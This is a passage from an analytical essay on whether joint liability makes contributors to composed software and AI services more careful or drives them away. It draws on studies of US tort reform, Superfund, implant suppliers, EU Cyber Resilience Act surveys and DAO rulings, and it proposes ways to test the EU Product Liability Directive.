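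Finally, somebody has to be paid to make repairs. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid for work on Log4j, and a registry could do the same for the components its members use most. A five-cent fee on a million payments a year would raise €50,000, enough for a part-time maintainer for B's model. If B wasn't interested, the maintainer could look after a separate copy, provided B's licence allowed it. Part of the money should go to a second person who checks every release before it is published. Collin had no such reviewer, and Jia Tan was able to publish the backdoor himself.

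## Does liability make contributors careful or drive them away?

If B could owe the clinic €90,000, it might test its model for false approvals before publishing it, or it might stop publishing. People who want every contributor to be liable expect the first response, while people who want to protect publishers expect the second and see liability as an added cost of contributing.

Liability can do both at once, but the two views predict different results. If wide liability deters carelessness, accidents should fall after a law widens it and rise after a law narrows it. If it works mainly as a tax, contributors should leave or release less, and those who stay should be about as careless as before. The number of departures also has to be weighed against the harm the departing contributors' parts had caused. If D's registry lost 20 of its 200 payment tools, and those 20 had caused half the wrong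 payments, most users would welcome the loss.

The answer may also depend on which contributors can monitor the others. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint liability where one party can monitor the rest, as a main contractor can on a building site. Where the parties act independently, joint liability may only frighten those who contributed little. In our example, A can monitor B to some extent by testing B's model before using it, but C has no way to test the model.

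### Accidental deaths after American states limited joint liability

Most American states have restricted joint liability, largely between 1985 and 1992. Typically, a defendant must now bear a minimum share of the blame, often 50%, before a victim can collect the whole loss from it. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) used these reforms to test how liability affects care. Using every American death certificate from 1981 to 2004, they compared the change in accidental deaths in states that had passed a reform with the change over the same years in states that hadn't. They also allowed for each state's long-term trend and for differences in income, unemployment and alcohol consumption.

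The study excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. The remaining deaths, mostly from falls, suffocation, drowning and fire, fell by 2.8% to 3.4% after a reform. That would mean roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer deaths a year if every state adopted one. Narrower liability was therefore associated with fewer deaths, the opposite of what a simple deterrence argument predicts.

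The published version, *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability* (2012), offers an explanation. A rich defendant that owes only its own share has a reason to bring everyone else who was careless into court. Even people who can't pay damages must then spend time and money defending themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Although dividing damages differently made defendants more careful, reducing the total they owed seems to have made them less careful for a while. After some states let defendants deduct whatever the victim's insurance had already paid, accidental deaths rose by about 4.5%, though the effect faded after four or five years.

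Several checks support the main finding. The joint-liability reforms had no effect on car deaths or overdoses, and deaths did not start to fall in the two years before a reform. The effect was similar for people who died outside hospital, so better medical treatment is an unlikely explanation. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka with a similar result. In American hospital records from 1994 to 2007, preventable childbirth complications fell after states reformed joint liability.

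However, in 2007 Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect on accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the earlier study counting overdoses and not allowing for separate state trends. Those are good reasons, but Carvell and colleagues' own finding evidently depends on such choices. The effect they found was also statistically clear only among children up to five and people of 65 or over. Landlords may well have repaired more staircases, but that is weak evidence about how software firms treat each other.

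The clinic's case may also differ from the average accident, because either A or C alone could have prevented the whole loss. For such cases, the model that Carvell and colleagues use predicts that both owners will take too little care if they split the loss, whereas under joint liability an owner who can pay keeps the full incentive to take care.

### Chemical spills and small firms

Superfund, the American toxic-waste law passed in 1980, makes those who contributed to a contaminated site pay for cleaning it up. Their liability is strict, joint and several. States have their own versions for less urgent sites. The number of states imposing strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence.

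*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used these differences to study injuries from chemical spills reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1995. The results are more informative about strict liability than about joint liability, although most of the strict-liability states had both. The estimates varied greatly with the method used.

| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with a similar state under negligence |
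|---|---|
| Compare states, allowing for their industry and population | More than twice as many |
| Also allow for lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Use each state's predicted likelihood of adopting strict liability | About half as many, partly offset by changes from year to year |

The third method addresses the possibility that the spills led to the laws. States with many past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison makes the laws look harmful. But the method works only if the factors that predict the law have no other effect on later injuries. Past spills probably don't meet that condition, because a state with leaky plants last year is likely to have them this year. A simpler comparison among strict-liability states found that injuries fell by about 10% in the five years after adoption, but it did not separate the law's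 effect from a general improvement in safety.

The results by firm size are more relevant to composed services. In strict-liability states, injuries rose with the number of small manufacturing plants but not with the number of large ones. In negligence states, they rose with the number of large plants. Alberini and Austin suspect that strict liability led large firms to pass dangerous work to small ones with little to lose. Austin and Alberini's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2001), a later version of the paper, adds that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow, so existing ones may have specialized in riskier work.

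They give an example from before Superfund. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Investigators later found Kepone dust covering the plant's floor and illegal discharges into the James River. The government fined the small company $3.8 million, but the company never paid, because by then it was worth $32.

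An AI firm could do the same far more cheaply because it can move a tool into a nearly empty company without building a factory or hiring anyone.

### Lawyers, settlements and new partners

Superfund's critics complained that too much of the money went to lawyers. Dixon (1994), in *Fixing Superfund*, reports estimates that the responsible parties had put 32% of their Superfund spending through 1991 toward legal and other costs of assigning liability. For insurers, the figure was 88% of what they paid out between 1986 and 1989. About $4 billion of the $11.3 billion that private firms had spent went to disputes and negotiations rather than cleanup.

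Superfund disputes were unusually expensive because the law covers waste that firms dumped decades earlier, often with poor records. Four owners with signed, matching logs should be able to divide a loss more cheaply. But much litigation isn't worthwhile when the loss is small. If each owner in the clinic's case spent €10,000 on lawyers and experts, together they would spend 44% of the sum in dispute.

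*Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability* (Chang and Sigman, 2000) tested a model of settlement on Superfund lawsuits and found that joint liability does not discourage settlements and may even encourage them. A possible reason is that a defendant who holds out while others settle for small amounts may have to pay the rest.

But liability can discourage people from getting involved at all. In *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields*, Chang and Sigman study why firms avoid buying contaminated land. They identify four reasons, all arising because a sale may add another defendant. They argue that the same effects could distort any decision that changes the number of people liable.

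A composed service could have this problem whenever it gains an owner. Suppose A, B and C split the €90,000 equally, so that C pays €30,000. If C had brought in a currency-exchange agent from a fifth company and all four split the loss, each would pay €22,500. C and its new partner would together pay €45,000, which is €15,000 more than C pays without the partner. C might therefore build its own currency-exchange agent, even if the other company's was better. Dividing the loss by the Shapley value would reduce this problem.

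### The suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

Medical implants are a closer parallel to B and C than toxic waste is. DuPont supplied the Teflon for a jaw implant that failed in many patients. The implant's maker went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had sold only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont generally won, but in 1993 it announced it would stop supplying material for permanent implants. Congress gave such suppliers legal protection in 1998.

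In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) measured how this surge in suppliers' liability risk affected new inventions. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other medical technology, but the surge had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for polymers, the plastics used in the implants. Evidently the suppliers kept inventing materials, and the firms that depended on them suffered.

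By analogy, B might keep publishing models but forbid clinics to use them. The loss would then fall on A and its customers, and it would not show up in a count of published models. DuPont's experience also suggests that a supplier who expects to win in court may still leave, since legal bills can exceed the profit from a cheap component, and B makes no profit.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a separate study by Galasso and Luo of lawsuits over medical devices, found that both the firms sued and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the firms' patenting did not slow. The decline could mean that liability kept useful devices off the market or that it stopped some dangerous ones. Researchers would need injury figures to tell which, since either would reduce the number of new products.

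### What open-source developers know about the Cyber Resilience Act

Legislators exempted most volunteers from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act after the Python Software Foundation warned about it, so the warning was never fully tested. The Act leaves compensation to other laws, so contributors' reactions to it can show how they respond to legal risk in general, but not to the risk of paying a victim.

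Surveys so far have mostly found that people know little about the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). In 2025, 62% of respondents to the survey behind the Linux Foundation's *Unaware and Uncertain* were not familiar or only slightly familiar with the Act, and over half of the non-commercial developers were unsure whether it affected them. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* surveyed 843 people, 23% more than the year before, and found no improvement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* puts the share who answered "not familiar at all" or "only slightly familiar" at 66%. In the United States and Canada it was 72%. With samples of this size, the rise from 62% to 66% could be due to chance.

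Because so many volunteers have never heard of the Act, it has probably driven few of them away so far, and it can't have made many of them more careful. Both could change as the main deadline in December 2027 approaches.

*CRA and Open Source*, by inno³, reports that a French survey found marked concern about the Act's effect on open-source projects. Only 70 people took part, half of them did not finish, and those most worried about the Act were probably the most likely to answer. Contributors can also be concerned without leaving. The stated aims of the *2026 Cybersecurity Resiliency Survey* (2026) were to measure awareness and readiness and to learn what support contributors need. Answers on those subjects would not show how many maintainers had closed a project because of the law. Public code archives would be better evidence, since they record when a maintainer abandons a project or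 changes its licence to exclude European users.

### Token holders after the partnership rulings

DAOs have reacted more visibly. In September 2025, ten months after the Lido ruling, Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt the DUNA, Wyoming's legal form for DAOs, and set aside about $16.5 million in tokens for taxes and legal defence. One stated reason was to protect voters from personal liability. But Uniswap might have adopted the form without the ruling, because Wyoming's law had been in force only since July 2024 and Uniswap also wanted an entity that could sign contracts and pay taxes.

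Foreign foundations are even harder to interpret. Years before any court called a DAO a partnership, token projects were registering foundations in Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, often for tax reasons or to avoid American securities law. A project that registers one now may just be following custom.

A drop in voting would be a better sign of fear, because the regulator that sued Ooki DAO counted only voters as members. Yet Lido's vote to hire lawyers, which was about the risk of being a partner, came a year after the judgment against Ooki DAO, so large holders were evidently still willing to vote. Small holders may have reacted differently, but turnout also depends on a token's price and the importance of the proposal, so a drop after a ruling would prove little by itself.

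If D's token holders respond to liability by adopting a legal wrapper, they have changed who owes the money, but they haven't left or started checking payment tools more carefully. Anyone arguing that liability deters harm needs evidence that the new entity then spends more on safety.

### How far these results apply to anonymous contributors

Most Superfund defendants were identifiable firms with land, equipment and money. C, a payments firm, resembles them because it has customers, a bank account and perhaps a licence to lose. A may too. Liability will probably make such firms more careful, but also lead to some attempts to move risky work elsewhere.

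B can leave by deleting a file in a minute, whereas a chemical firm must sell or close a plant. If B uses a pseudonym or lives abroad, C also can't easily bring it into court, so the mechanism that Carvell and colleagues propose fails. Liability would then mostly affect volunteers who publish under their own names, and they are probably more careful than the anonymous ones. A registry that verified its contributors' identities could restore the mechanism, but some honest contributors would leave just because of the identity check.

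### A direct test after December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers a chance to measure how liability affects contributors. But it would be misleading to compare contributors who live in countries that apply it from 9 December 2026 with those who live in countries that are late. The delay may last only a few months, and a Swedish developer whose tool injures a patient in Hungary may be liable under Hungarian law.

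A better study would compare similar components that the Directive treats differently. Researchers could follow paid tools, which it covers, and free non-commercial ones, which it exempts, from a year before the change to a year after. For each group they would count new releases, withdrawals, bans on European users, and injuries per million uses. They would also need to count tools that switch from paid to free, since each switch could be mistaken for the withdrawal of a paid tool and the release of a free one.

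Wrong payments could serve as a check, as overdoses did in the American study. The Directive should have little effect on them because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If wrong payments fell as much as injuries did, better models would be a more likely explanation than the law. The researchers would have to finish before December 2027, because most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply then and would confuse the results.

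D could run a cleaner experiment by randomly assigning new payment tools to one of two contracts. One would make an owner liable only for its own share of a loss, and the other would make it liable for the whole loss up to €5,000. D would then compare how many owners in each group completed their listing, how many remained a year later, and how many wrong payments their tools made.

The size of the experiment depends on the effect D hopes to find. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, D would need about 47,000 payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. To detect a fall of 3%, roughly what Carvell and colleagues found for accidental deaths, it would need about 17 million in each group. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but one faulty tool can make the same mistake hundreds of times, so D would also need many different tools.
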